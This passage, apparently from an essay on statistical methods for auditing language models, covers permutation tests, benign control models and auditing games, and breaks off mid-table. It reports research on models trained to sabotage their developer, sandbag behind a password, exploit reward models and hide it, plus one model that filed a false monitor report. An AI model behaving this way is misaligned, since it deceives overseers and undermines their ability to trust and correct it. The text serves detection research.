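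The universal null hypothesis is more plausible in an audit than in epidemiology, because a model may have none of the 200 hidden objectives on an auditor's list. Rothman's doubt about exact nulls is still reasonable, since two models with different training will probably differ slightly on almost everything. With enough prompts, an auditor will detect many of these differences, and no correction for multiple comparisons will remove them because they are real. The auditor can instead test whether a difference exceeds the minimum size that would matter.

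*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, an article in the *BMJ*, objects that the correction makes a finding's meaning depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. It compares using the correction to ordering 20 laboratory tests for a patient and learning only that some are abnormal. Frane replies that the comparison fits a single overall test, while Bonferroni supports a separate conclusion about each hypothesis, even when some of the other effects are real. The dependence is real, but it is hard to see how an auditor could avoid it after choosing a finding because it beat 199 others.

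*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) makes a narrower version of the objection, arguing that family-wise error matters only to researchers who draw a conclusion about the joint hypothesis that all the nulls are true. On this view, an auditor who reports 200 separate results about 200 separate candidates doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' rule as long as no result gets special emphasis. But "this model has a hidden objective" is a conclusion about the joint hypothesis, since any of the 200 candidates could have led to it.

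Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, accept that there is a problem but prefer to solve it by fitting one model to all the effects together, which pulls the estimates towards each other (partial pooling). Standard corrections leave the estimates unchanged and widen the intervals around them.

How strict partial pooling is depends on how much the true effects vary. In the earlier example of 200 candidates with 100 prompts per arm, a measured rise has a standard error of 4.2 points. If the true effects follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, a candidate needs a measured rise of about 16 points before its true effect has a 95% probability of being positive. That is stricter than Bonferroni, which requires 15. If the standard deviation is 6 points, a rise of 8.5 is enough, compared with 7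 for a single uncorrected test. So partial pooling is stricter when there is less to find, without anyone having to choose an error rate.

This suits an audit of many modest tendencies better than a search for one hidden objective, because it can shrink a single large effect almost to nothing, as in the earlier shrinkage example. A statistical model that assumes most effects are near zero and a few are large would work better for that search, but its results would depend on how many large effects the auditor expects.

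The pooling also has to cover the comparisons the auditor wants to report. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a study of how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general claims, cites this argument as a reason not to correct. Its model pools across participants and across the scientific conclusions they read, which does not by itself shrink a comparison between, say, people and language models. An auditor who pools across prompts but tests each candidate separately still has a multiple comparisons problem.

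Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, say that informal judgement may be defensible when an analysis targets one focused question. A broad search for hidden objectives has no such focus. Pawitan and Sjölander add that fields tend to adopt formal corrections when they have more leads than they can pursue. Genetics adopted them after years in which few reported links between genes and traits replicated. Investigator agents put auditors in a similar position, since these agents can produce leads much faster than people can check them.

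The best argument for leniency is that a miss can be worse than a false alarm. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy*, drawing on Greenland's work, uses airport metal detectors to show that correction can do harm, because a missed weapon is so dangerous. The comparison works for audits only if a false alarm has minor consequences. A passenger who sets off the detector gets a quick search, and the alarm isn't treated as proof that the passenger is a terrorist. In an audit, the equivalent of that search is another round of prompts.

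In the base-rate example, the audit without correction produces 5.75 leads on average and catches the real objective 80% of the time. With Bonferroni, it produces 0.26 leads and catches the objective 21% of the time. Skipping the correction therefore requires about nine extra follow-ups for each extra real objective found, assuming that a follow-up establishes whether a lead is real. If a follow-up is a few hundred prompts and the objective is sabotage of safety research, the extra work is obviously worthwhile. If only one audit in 100 had a real objective to find, it would take about 840 extra follow-ups to find each one, which might still be acceptable for an automated check but not for one that takes a researcher a week.

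Strict correction also makes a clean result easy to overinterpret. An audit that uses 295 prompts per arm and corrects for 200 tests has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a behaviour from 2% to about 10.5% of replies, but it will usually miss a rise to 6%. Developers who publish a clean audit should therefore state the smallest effect it could reliably have detected.

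## Shuffling labels to learn what chance produces

Most of the corrections described so far use a formula for what chance would produce. These formulas rest on assumptions that may not hold in an audit, such as that replies are independent. An auditor can instead measure what chance produces by shuffling the data.

Suppose a target recommends its developer's browser in 16 of 100 replies to users who mention work and in 4 of 100 replies to users who don't, a rise of 12 points. If mentioning work makes no difference, the labels "work" and "no work" could just as well be attached to the 200 replies in any other order. The auditor therefore shuffles the labels, keeping 100 of each, leaves the replies alone and calculates the rise again. After repeating this *B* times, the auditor calculates

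*p* = (1 + number of shuffled results at least as large as the real one)/(*B* + 1).

With 999 shuffles, about four will reach 12 points by luck, so *p* is about 5/1,000, or 0.005. The collection of shuffled results is called a permutation null.

The formula adds 1 because the real order is one of the possible orders. Without the 1, *p* could be zero. Phipson and Smyth, in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), warn that many software packages return such zeros, which are especially harmful when researchers correct for multiple tests. A p-value of zero stays significant after a Bonferroni correction for any number of tests. With 999 shuffles, the formula can't give a *p* below 0.001, so an auditor who needs 0.00025 to satisfy a Bonferroni correction for 200 tests must run at least 3,999 shuffles.

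Shuffling is also useful when chance would produce something other than zero. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) looks for benchmark questions on which models that read images do no better with the image than without it. These made up 20.2% of the questions, but shuffling the no-image scores across questions gave 17.0% on average, so chance could account for most of the 20.2%. The observed share was 3.2 points above that average and higher than in any of the 999 shuffles.

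### Which labels an auditor can swap

A permutation test assumes exchangeability: if the null hypothesis is true, every order of the labels was equally likely. Related batches of prompts break this assumption. Suppose an investigator agent writes 20 scenarios, ten set at work and ten elsewhere, and turns each into ten prompts. All ten replies to a scenario about a web-design firm might mention browsers. Shuffling the 200 prompts individually would spread those replies across both arms, although in the real data they always fall in the same arm. The shuffled rises would then be too small, and the real rise would look more significant than it is. If replies from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the true standard error is nearly twice the estimate from the shuffles, and a one-sided test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive about 20% of the time.

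The auditor can fix this by shuffling whole scenarios, so that all ten prompts from a scenario keep the same label. There are 184,756 ways to label ten of 20 scenarios as work. There are only 20 ways to label three of six, so with six scenarios the p-value can't fall below 0.05, however many prompts each scenario has. Writing more scenarios is therefore usually better than writing more prompts for each one.

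Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated health data in which each participant contributed between 8 and 30 similar records. Tests that treated the records as independent gave false positives in 70% to 80% of simulations instead of the intended 5%, and adding participants didn't help. Shuffling labels between whole participants brought the rate down to between 2.5% and 10%, which is compatible with 5% given the 40 to 60 simulations in each setting.

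If every batch contains both labels, the auditor should shuffle within batches instead. *AgentProv* (2026), a method for checking which model a company really provides to its customers, sends the same prompt templates to two services and shuffles the services' labels only within each template. An auditor who gives a target and a baseline model the same prompts can similarly swap the two replies to each prompt.

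A shuffle can also remove too much. Suppose a model favours its developer's products slightly more with students, and slightly more with users who write in German. The two effects will add up for students who write in German, even if the model doesn't treat that combination specially. Shuffling the descriptions of the users removes both effects, so the real data will show stronger favouritism towards this group than the shuffled data, and the auditor may wrongly report that the model targets German-speaking students.

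In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) built 150 datasets in which identities such as caste and gender had separate effects but no interaction. A common rule flags a group if it lies further from the average than either of its identities does alone. With ordinary shuffles, this rule wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 groups in each dataset. The researchers instead measured each group's distance from the sum of its separate effects, and used a null that kept those effects and removed only the interaction. This method flagged an average of 0.09 groups per dataset. It did worse when they rounded the answers to a questionnaire's scale, wrongly flagging at least one group in 20% of datasets.

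### Repeating the search inside every shuffle

The p-value of 0.005 for the browser is valid only if the auditor had a single candidate. If the browser was the best of 200 independent candidates, the auditor has to repeat the whole search after each shuffle, scoring all 200 candidates and keeping the best. About half of these shuffled searches would produce a rise of at least 12 points, so the correct p-value is about 0.5.

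Alve measured how much this matters by simulating studies with 40 participants and no real effect. The analyst chose the best of several prediction methods and then ran one of two permutation tests. The first shuffled the labels but kept the winning method, and the second chose the best method again after every shuffle. With one candidate method, the tests were identical. With eight, the first test gave false positives 24% of the time and the second 4%. These rates come from only 25 to 30 simulations, so they are imprecise, but the direction of the difference matches theory. Eight independent tests would give at least one false positive 34% of the time, and methods that use the same data should do so less often because their results overlap.

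Every step that used the labels, including any tuning, has to be repeated for each shuffle. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) describes classifiers trained on a language model's internal states, and one of its tests repeated the tuning for each of 1,000 shuffles. But as Alve points out, this can't correct for choices the analyst made earlier, while developing the analysis and looking at results, so the auditor has to settle the whole procedure before the final test.

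Repeating an AI agent's search is harder, though often affordable. At the price of Miao and colleagues' data-analysis agents, 99 repeats would cost about $166 and allow a p-value as low as 0.01. Those agents worked on a fixed dataset, but an investigator agent creates its data by talking to the target, so shuffling old transcripts can't show what it would have asked next. If the agent is comparing two models, the auditor could run extra audits in which one of the two, chosen at random, answers each conversation. These audits would show how large a difference the agent tends to report when the labels mean nothing. The auditor could also run the agent on a benign control model known not to have the objective.

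Physicists call this problem the look-elsewhere effect. A new particle of unknown mass could appear as a bump anywhere on a graph, so they have to scan the whole graph. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) distinguishes the local p-value, the chance of a bump as significant as the one observed at one particular mass, from the global p-value, the chance of one anywhere in the search. The CDF experiment searched 5,036 distributions for anything unexpected. Even with one test of each, about seven would be expected to exceed three standard errors by chance. The physicists therefore ran the entire search on simulated data that contained only known physics, and recorded the most significant bump each time.

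Auditors have no equally trustworthy simulation of an innocent model. Physicists also have a safety margin because they require five standard errors before claiming a discovery. Grosso and colleagues say this margin compensates for the parts of the search that nobody counts, such as other analyses at the same laboratory. An audit that uses a threshold of 0.05 has no such margin, so it is more important for the auditor to say exactly which searches the p-value covers.

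### Comparing each candidate with the best of every shuffle

When the list of candidates is fixed, the maximum-statistic method tests all of them with one set of shuffles. In each shuffle, the auditor applies the same new order of labels to every candidate and records only the highest score. A candidate passes at the 0.05 level if no more than about 5% of the shuffles produce a highest score at least as high as the candidate's own. If all the candidates are false, the chance that any of them passes is about 5%.

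This method allows for overlap between candidates. Two wordings that rise and fall together in the real data do the same in the shuffles, because the replies stay the same. In the earlier example with 100 prompts per arm, the threshold would be a rise of about 15 points for 200 independent candidates. If the 200 were 20 ideas in ten equivalent wordings each, the threshold would drop to about 12 points without the auditor having to estimate the number of ideas. The auditor should first divide each score by its standard error to put the scores on a comparable scale. Otherwise, a candidate tested on 20 prompts could set an unreasonably high threshold for all the others, because its score will vary much more between shuffles than that of a candidate tested on 500.

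Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, searched 1,089 locations inside Mistral-7B, a small language model, for places where demographic groups that answer surveys similarly also have similar internal representations. Robbani measured this as a correlation between the groups' distances in survey answers and their distances inside the model, for six pairs of attributes such as age and political party.

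Most of the locations were attention heads, components that move information between words. When Robbani shuffled the groups' labels, the best of the 1,024 heads reached a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 in the top 5% of shuffles, depending on the attributes. Someone who saw only one head with a correlation of 0.4 could easily have been impressed. The best real correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, and all six passed the test.

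An effect that passes the shuffling test can still be overestimated because of the winner's curse. For age and party, the best head's correlation fell from 0.74 to about 0.6 when Robbani chose the head on some of the data and scored it on the rest. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32, and the head chosen varied greatly from one split to another.

Robbani also tested whether the model uses this information, by copying internal activity from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another and checking whether the answers shifted towards the first group's real opinions. Each pair of attributes had 240 tests, with 20 questions for each of 12 pairs of groups. When all 240 tests were treated as independent, two attribute pairs had p-values of 0.0005 after correcting for a search through 32 layers. But the 20 tests for each pair of groups were related, and correcting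 for the search did not account for that. When each pair of groups was treated as a single unit, the two p-values rose to 0.066 and 0.122.

### JANUS and its decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents JANUS, a shuffling method for auditing language models' errors. An auditor could use it to look for a hidden objective by replacing the count of wrong answers with a count of replies that favour the developer.

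JANUS starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the prompts, such as whether a question is long, and splits the prompts into a discovery set and a holdout set. On the discovery set, it calculates the difference in error rate between prompts with and without each property. It then creates decoy properties, each made by picking a real property at random and shuffling its yes and no labels across the prompts, so that any difference in error rate for a decoy is due to chance.

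The decoys determine how large a difference must be to pass. If there are *L* real properties and *K* decoys, and *R* real properties and *D* decoys exceed a given threshold, the estimated share of false findings is

(*L*/*K*) × *D*/*R*.

For example, with ten properties and 200 decoys, if six properties and eight decoys exceed the threshold, the estimate is 0.05 × 8/6, or about 7%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It then tests each passing property on the holdout set and confirms it if the difference has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points, with enough prompts in both groups.

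Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 questions they had written, which asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. They deliberately made some questions harder by requiring three lookups instead of one to get from a project to its code. The model got 65% of the three-lookup questions wrong and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. Five of the six involved the three-lookup questions, so they are closer to one finding than five. The sixth was that the model made fewer errors when the relevant rows came late in the tables.

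JANUS tested seven properties on a sample from MuSiQue and 41 on a sample from LongBench v2, both public benchmarks, and confirmed none. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties showed a difference of at least 10 points in the discovery set. Only one, with a difference of 36 points, exceeded the decoys' 95th percentile, and its difference shrank to 5 points in the holdout set.

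Repantis and colleagues compared JANUS with exact permutation tests, which calculate the p-value from every possible order of the labels instead of a random sample. On the controlled questions, these tests selected four properties at an uncorrected 0.05, two with Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%, and six with Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%. The last rule can select more than the uncorrected test because it allows p-values up to 0.06 when six of ten properties pass. The maximum-statistic method selected three. All the selected properties passed the holdout check, and no method selected anything on the public benchmarks.

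To measure false alarms, they shuffled the errors 50,000 times, which broke any real link between the errors and the properties. They also simulated single real differences of various sizes. The table compares JANUS with Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, and its last column gives the true difference at which JANUS had about 80% power.

| Audit | Properties | Decoys | Any false selection: JANUS | Any false selection: Benjamini–Hochberg | Any false confirmation: JANUS | Any false confirmation: Benjamini–Hochberg | Difference for 80% power |
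|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 10 | 200 | 11.0% | 5.4% | 3.3% | 1.4% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 100 | 9.9% | 6.6% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 100 | 23.0% | 4.6% | 8.5% | 1.4% | 46–47 points |

The 23% rate is mostly due to too few decoys. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, a single property passes if its difference is larger than every decoy's, because the estimated share of false findings is then zero. If all 141 differences were independent noise of the same size, the largest would belong to a real property 41/141 of the time, or 29%. Overlap between the properties probably explains why the observed rate was lower. Using 1,000 decoys reduced the observed rate to about 10%.

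The low power matters more for interpreting the benchmark results. JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points in fewer than 10% of simulations, so finding nothing on MuSiQue and LongBench v2 is only weak evidence that no such differences exist. Repantis and colleagues don't claim that JANUS is better than Benjamini–Hochberg, and exact permutation tests seem better for an auditor with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties. The holdout check is useful with either method.

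### Randomising the network

When an audit looks inside the model, the auditor can randomise the network instead of the labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because they did not correct for the number of places tested.

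The paper gives a similar example with BERT, an early language model, whose weights were random, so it had learned nothing. When 300 film reviews were passed through the model, several patterns in its internal activity were correlated at *p* < 0.05 with whether a review was positive. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the activity) also predicted this better than guessing.

Correcting for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, but it doesn't solve the problem with the probe. Layers with random weights still pass on information about the words in a review, and words such as "terrible" are enough to predict sentiment. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network computes sentiment. The paper's solution is to randomize the network's weights 100 times, train a new probe each time, and apply the permutation formula to these 100 results instead of results from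 shuffled labels.

On this test, probes on the trained BERT beat guessing at every layer, but none did detectably better than probes on the random networks. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers detectably beat those on the random networks. A third experiment used another small model, Pythia-160M, to predict the location of places from their names. The initial representations of the words explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end of the network.

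Suppose an auditor trains a probe that can tell when a target is about to recommend its developer's browser. If a probe trained on a randomised copy of the target does just as well on the same prompts, it is probably picking up the word "browser" in the prompt. But doing better than the randomised copy is weak evidence of a hidden objective, because any trained model has learned a great deal that a random one hasn't. Different nulls rule out different explanations, and an auditor can use more than one. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) covers 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data, and its strictest check requires a result to exceed the 95th percentile of every null.

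### Biases that the null shares

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, argue that a convincing result is evidence only if it would be unlikely to appear when the claim is false. They measure its strength as

P(convincing | claim true)/P(convincing | claim false).

If an audit produced a convincing report for 90% of models with a hidden objective and 60% of models without one, a convincing report would multiply the odds of a hidden objective by only 1.5, however detailed it was.

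Kamitani and Shirakawa consider the objection that competent researchers already measure the denominator of this fraction with permutation tests. They agree that this is good practice, but reply that a null distribution built inside the same pipeline shares the pipeline's biases, including its selection rule and any leakage of the answers into the analysis. Repeating the search inside each shuffle accounts for the selection rule but not for biases in the measurements themselves.

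Suppose the judge tends to mistake businesslike replies for promotional ones. Replies to users who mention work are more businesslike, so the judge gives them higher scores for favouritism, even though the target recommends its developer's products no more often. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between work and high scores, so the null distribution doesn't reflect the judge's bias, and the real result falls far outside it. The permutation test correctly rules out chance, but the auditor would be wrong to conclude that the target is biased.

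Kamitani and Shirakawa give an example from research that reconstructs what a person saw from brain scans. Researchers made some reconstructions using features from CLIP, a model that links images and text. When they used CLIP's features again to compare each reconstruction with the true image and one alternative, the reconstruction matched the true image about 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. Comparing pixels instead gave results near chance. An audit runs a similar risk when the same model is both investigator and judge, as in Reflection's audit of Beam, because the model may create the kinds of situation that it tends to score as violations.

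Their remedy is to run the whole procedure, including the selection rule, on independent data where the claim is known to be false. In the example of the biased judge, the auditor could give the same prompts to a model known not to favour the developer. If its replies to users who mention work also scored higher, the judge would be the likely cause. Kamitani and Shirakawa warn that an auditor can't always remove the thing being tested without changing something else. The false-alarm rate also varies between scenarios, so a rate measured on familiar ones may be too low for new ones.

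## Benign control models and how auditing games count wrong guesses

Shuffling labels can't show what an audit would find in an innocent model, because every shuffle reuses the target's own replies. Innocent models also produce alarming transcripts when an investigator agent works hard enough to provoke them, and the only way to learn how often is to audit some. A benign control model, one known not to have the objective sought, goes through the same audit as the target, with the same seed instructions, investigator, judge and rule for choosing what to report. (A copy of the target with random weights can't do this job, because it would produce gibberish.)

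Without controls, a count of bad transcripts is hard to interpret. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), an outside evaluator's assessment of Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6, criticises Anthropic for not indicating how often, or in what way, a model could misbehave before the behaviour suggested dangerous goals. METR rated this a minor issue. Controls provide part of the answer by showing how often models without such goals misbehave.

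### Ranking a target against its controls

Suppose the auditor runs the whole audit on the target and on *n* controls, and gives each model one score, such as the highest score that any candidate objective reached. If the target is just another innocent model, it is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. So

*p* = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the target)/(*n* + 1).

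The p-value is calculated as in a permutation test, with control models in place of shuffles. An auditor can make a thousand shuffles in seconds but may struggle to find three controls. A target that outscores all *n* controls gets a p-value of 1/(*n* + 1), which is 1/3 with two controls. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 controls, and 0.01 takes 99.

Longer audits don't make up for having few controls. Ten thousand conversations with each of two controls would measure those two models very precisely, but the auditor would still have seen only two benign models. The number of candidates doesn't change how many controls are needed, because each control's score is the best from its own full search. Nineteen controls are enough whether the search covers 20 candidates or 20,000.

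An auditor with fewer controls can assume that innocent models' scores follow a normal distribution. With five controls, the target would have to score about 2.3 standard deviations above the controls' average to reach a p-value of 0.05. With two controls, it would have to score about 7.7 standard deviations above, and two scores are too few to check the assumption.

### What makes a control comparable

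The ranking argument assumes that, apart from the hidden objective, the target is interchangeable with the controls. The ideal control would be the target with the objective removed, but the closest an auditor can usually get is the same starting model after the same kind of training on harmless material.

The kind of training matters because training has side effects. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours and had an agent investigate them. They then scanned 11,060 transcripts of these investigations for behaviours that nobody had planted. In 2,240 transcripts, about a fifth, the target finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message as well. All but five of these came from models trained with a method called KTO, and the cause was a bug in the training data, which the researchers then fixed. An auditor who compared one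 of these models with its starting model would have found a large, real difference unrelated to a hidden objective. A control trained on data with the same bug would have behaved the same way.

The starting model is still worth checking. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a copy of Llama 3.3 to exploit errors in a reward model and hide that it did so. Among the 20 strongest features (recurring patterns of internal activity), they found one that was active when the model exploited an error. In the original Llama, the same feature was mainly active on chemistry and other technical text, so its activity alone is not a sign of the hidden objective.

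Controls from the target's developer may share its objective. If all of a company's models favour its products, the target will rank near the middle and appear benign. Other developers' models avoid this problem but differ from the target in many other ways, so it seems best to use some of each. Nobody can be certain that a production model is benign, but researchers who train their own control at least know what they tried to put into it.

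Related controls also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Nineteen versions of one starting model show how much scores vary with the final stage of training, but not how much they vary between starting models. Using many prompts from a few scenarios creates the same problem.

### Anthropic's three saboteurs

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (January 2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would catch a model that was sabotaging the company. They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal systems, and trained three saboteurs on replies from a model instructed to sabotage Anthropic's work. That model was told to be subtle in the replies used for two of the saboteurs and blatant in those used for the third. The researchers also trained one of the subtle saboteurs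 on invented documents about why Claude had turned against the company. They didn't train any of the three to evade an audit.

The two benign models were the starting model and a copy trained on documents derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The copy is a good control for training on documents. But neither control was trained on a sabotage-free version of the saboteurs' coding transcripts, so side effects of training on transcripts could also have helped to distinguish the saboteurs from the controls.

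Anthropic's internal version of Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions, using the settings of a real pre-release audit. Sam Bowman, who reviews the results of Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. Bowman classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability of over 97% of being a saboteur and each benign model less than 50%.

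The agent alone would have caught only the blatant saboteur, which stood out in both the agent's written summary and the average scores. The other two saboteurs had average scores no worse than the benign models', and the agent didn't flag them in its summary. But the evidence was in the transcripts, including one in which a model considering an unauthorised request wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The judge had flagged nearly all such transcripts individually, but the agent missed the evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other kinds of erratic misbehaviour. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those that scored high for bizarre behaviour.

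Averages fail here because rare sabotage barely changes them. If a model sabotages its task in 1% of transcripts, and those transcripts score 9 out of 10 instead of 2, its average rises by only 0.07. Innocent models could easily differ from each other by more than that.

It also helps to look for behaviour that benign models never show. Before the game, Treutlein and colleagues had a judge look for any flaw that might indicate sabotage, and the judge found some even in the benign models. The judge found none in those models when looking only for clear sabotage, such as destructive actions that couldn't be mistakes.

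The benign models raised red flags during the game. In the most notable case, the starting model, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. Bowman looked for more clear examples of sabotage by the benign models and couldn't substantiate any. An auditor who examined only that model and stopped at the first striking transcript might have reported it as a saboteur.

Both benign models also scored worse than Anthropic's released Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the agent's scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the released model's. But the same comparison would have made the two benign models look like saboteurs too, so the released model would have been a poor control.

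If each of the five models was equally likely to be benign or a saboteur, the chance of guessing all five labels correctly is 1 in 2⁵, or 1 in 32. If the auditor knew that exactly three were saboteurs, the chance is 1 in 10, because there are ten ways to choose them. Bowman's stated confidence suggests that the auditor did not know the number. Someone who knew it was three, and was over 97% sure that each of three models was a saboteur, would have at most 9% left to share between the other two, and "less than 50%" would be an odd description of that.

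Bowman had found transcripts of overt sabotage by all three saboteurs, so luck isn't a serious explanation in either case. But the game included too few models to estimate precisely how often such audits go wrong. With no false accusations against two benign models, the 95% upper limit on the false-accusation rate is 78%. Bowman caught all three saboteurs, but the 95% lower limit on the detection rate is only 37%. He also knew to look for sabotage, so the game didn't test an open-ended search for an unknown objective.

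### Games that reward any correct guess

Auditing games for open-ended searches usually count only successes. In AuditBench, each of the 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and has been trained not to confess it. The investigator agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, works until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then narrows its findings to at most ten predictions. It succeeds if a judge decides that any of them captures the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many text openings for the target to continue.

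This is a reasonable way to compare tools, since the agent gets the same ten guesses with each one, but the score leaves out the wrong guesses. If the agent names ten different behaviours every time and one of them matches in each successful run, about 94% of its predictions don't describe the planted behaviour even with the best tool. The agent's instructions encourage many guesses. They tell it that a behaviour has been planted, ask it to finish close to the limit if the evidence supports that many, and tell it to keep candidates it is less confident about. Since every target in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, the success rates can't show what the agent would report about a clean model.

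Some of the unmatched predictions may be true. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the starting model had quirks of its own, which complicates the scoring. But their scan for unplanted behaviours suggests that few of these quirks were substantial. Apart from the bug that made models write the user's messages, the flagged behaviours they retested appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 new replies.

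An agent is also more likely to succeed by luck if it makes ten guesses instead of one. It might suspect any chatbot of flattery, and if it always listed flattery, it would succeed on every model with that behaviour. If each guess had a 3% chance of matching by luck, at least one of ten independent guesses would match 26% of the time. The researchers could measure how often lucky matches occur without running any new audits, by scoring each list of predictions against the 13 behaviours that its target doesn't have.

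Pooling several runs has a similar effect. It raised the success rate of Anthropic's 2025 investigator agent in its auditing game from 13% to 42%. For comparison, four independent runs at the 13% rate would produce at least one correct answer 1 − 0.87⁴ = 43% of the time. The only target in the game was a model with a hidden goal, so neither success rate measures how often the agent would falsely accuse a clean model. Anthropic had also used the game while developing the agent, and warns that the results may not carry over to other models. A different Anthropic agent, which builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, was evaluated on models with and without the behaviour. Its tests distinguished the two in 88% of runs.

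Suppose an auditor pools ten independent runs. If the model has a hidden objective, each run has a 13% chance of naming it. On a clean model, each run has a 30% chance of naming a false one. The 30% is invented, since neither study measured it. The table compares accusing the model if any run names an objective with accusing it only if two runs name the same one.

| Rule | Names the real objective | Accuses a clean model, errors spread over 20 objectives | Accuses a clean model, errors spread over 2 objectives |
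|---|---|---|---|
| Any one run | 75% | 97% | 97% |
| Two runs agree | 38% | 18% | 73% |

Requiring runs to agree works well if they make different mistakes. But runs of the same agent probably make similar ones, especially if they start from the same information. When AuditBench's agents could read summaries of Petri's transcripts, half of the runs that read them used their own questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Agents without the summaries almost never raised self-preservation.

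Auditors need benign controls even when a model confesses. One of AuditBench's tools alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest, but targets altered this way often admitted to misalignment they didn't have. The agent succeeded in only 22.3% of runs with this tool, well below its success rate without it. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs completed the words "The next time I'm deployed" with a plan to sabotage Anthropic. An auditor should give the same words to some innocent models before relying on this completion as evidence.

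### Counting false accusations

At least one game does penalise false accusations. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained five models, two of which hid their abilities. Each sandbagger had to do at least 10 percentage points better on some test when the prompt contained a password. The three benign models could score no more than 5 points below the models they started from, but they were allowed distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. To win, the blue team had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each benign model at most 50%, with understandable evidence for every accusation.

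After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. Taylor and Bloom report that the team gave all three benign models a probability of sandbagging above 90%, gave one of the sandbaggers 25%, and recommended that sandbagger as "the only model that should be deployed". With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team got two right. Labeling all five models sandbaggers would also have got two right, and would have earned a perfect score in a game that counted only the sandbaggers caught.

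Most of the blue team's methods also gave positive results on benign models. The benign models' odd habits made transcripts look suspicious, and double negatives set off a probe meant to detect deception. Training a model on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved benign models too. The blue team had little way of knowing how much improvement to expect from a benign model, because the rules didn't let it compare the five models with each other and its only known benign model was much weaker. One of the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so a weak model was a particularly unhelpful control.

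The red team gave the benign models habits chosen to mislead the blue team, so ordinary models should attract fewer false accusations. Taylor and colleagues also say that ten models, including those from an easier trial game, and one blue team are too few to estimate error rates.

Taylor and Bloom distinguish their game from a search for a hidden objective, because their blue team weighed evidence about a hypothesis fixed in advance. In such a game, an auditor's probabilities can be scored directly with the Brier score, which is the average of (probability − truth)², where truth is 1 for a guilty model and 0 for an innocent one. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% for every model scores 0.25. The blue team's first answers score at least 0.60. Bowman's answers in the saboteur game score about 0.10 at most.

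An open-ended search needs a different score, because the auditor has to name the objective. One option is to audit a mixture of models with and without planted objectives, give one point for naming a planted objective, and subtract *c* points for each false objective named in either kind of model. An objective that nobody planted should count as false only if it also fails a test on new prompts against the controls, so that auditors don't lose points for finding real quirks. An auditor who is right with probability *q* gains *q* − *c*(1 − *q*) points on average by naming an objective. This is positive only if *q* is above *c*/(1 + *c*), so the choice of *c* determines how sure an auditor should be before naming one. The threshold is about 1% for *c* = 0.01, 9% for *c* = 0.1 and 50% for *c* = 1.

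Suppose three auditors each examine ten models with a planted objective and ten clean models. Auditor A names ten objectives for every model, 200 in total, of which six are correct and 194 are false. Auditor B names only objectives that pass a test on new prompts. B finds four planted objectives and names three false ones, one of them in a clean model. Auditor C never names anything.

| Auditor | Planted objectives found | False objectives named | Any-correct-guess score | *c* = 0.01 | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 1 |
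|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 194 | 60% | 4.06 | −13.4 | −188 |
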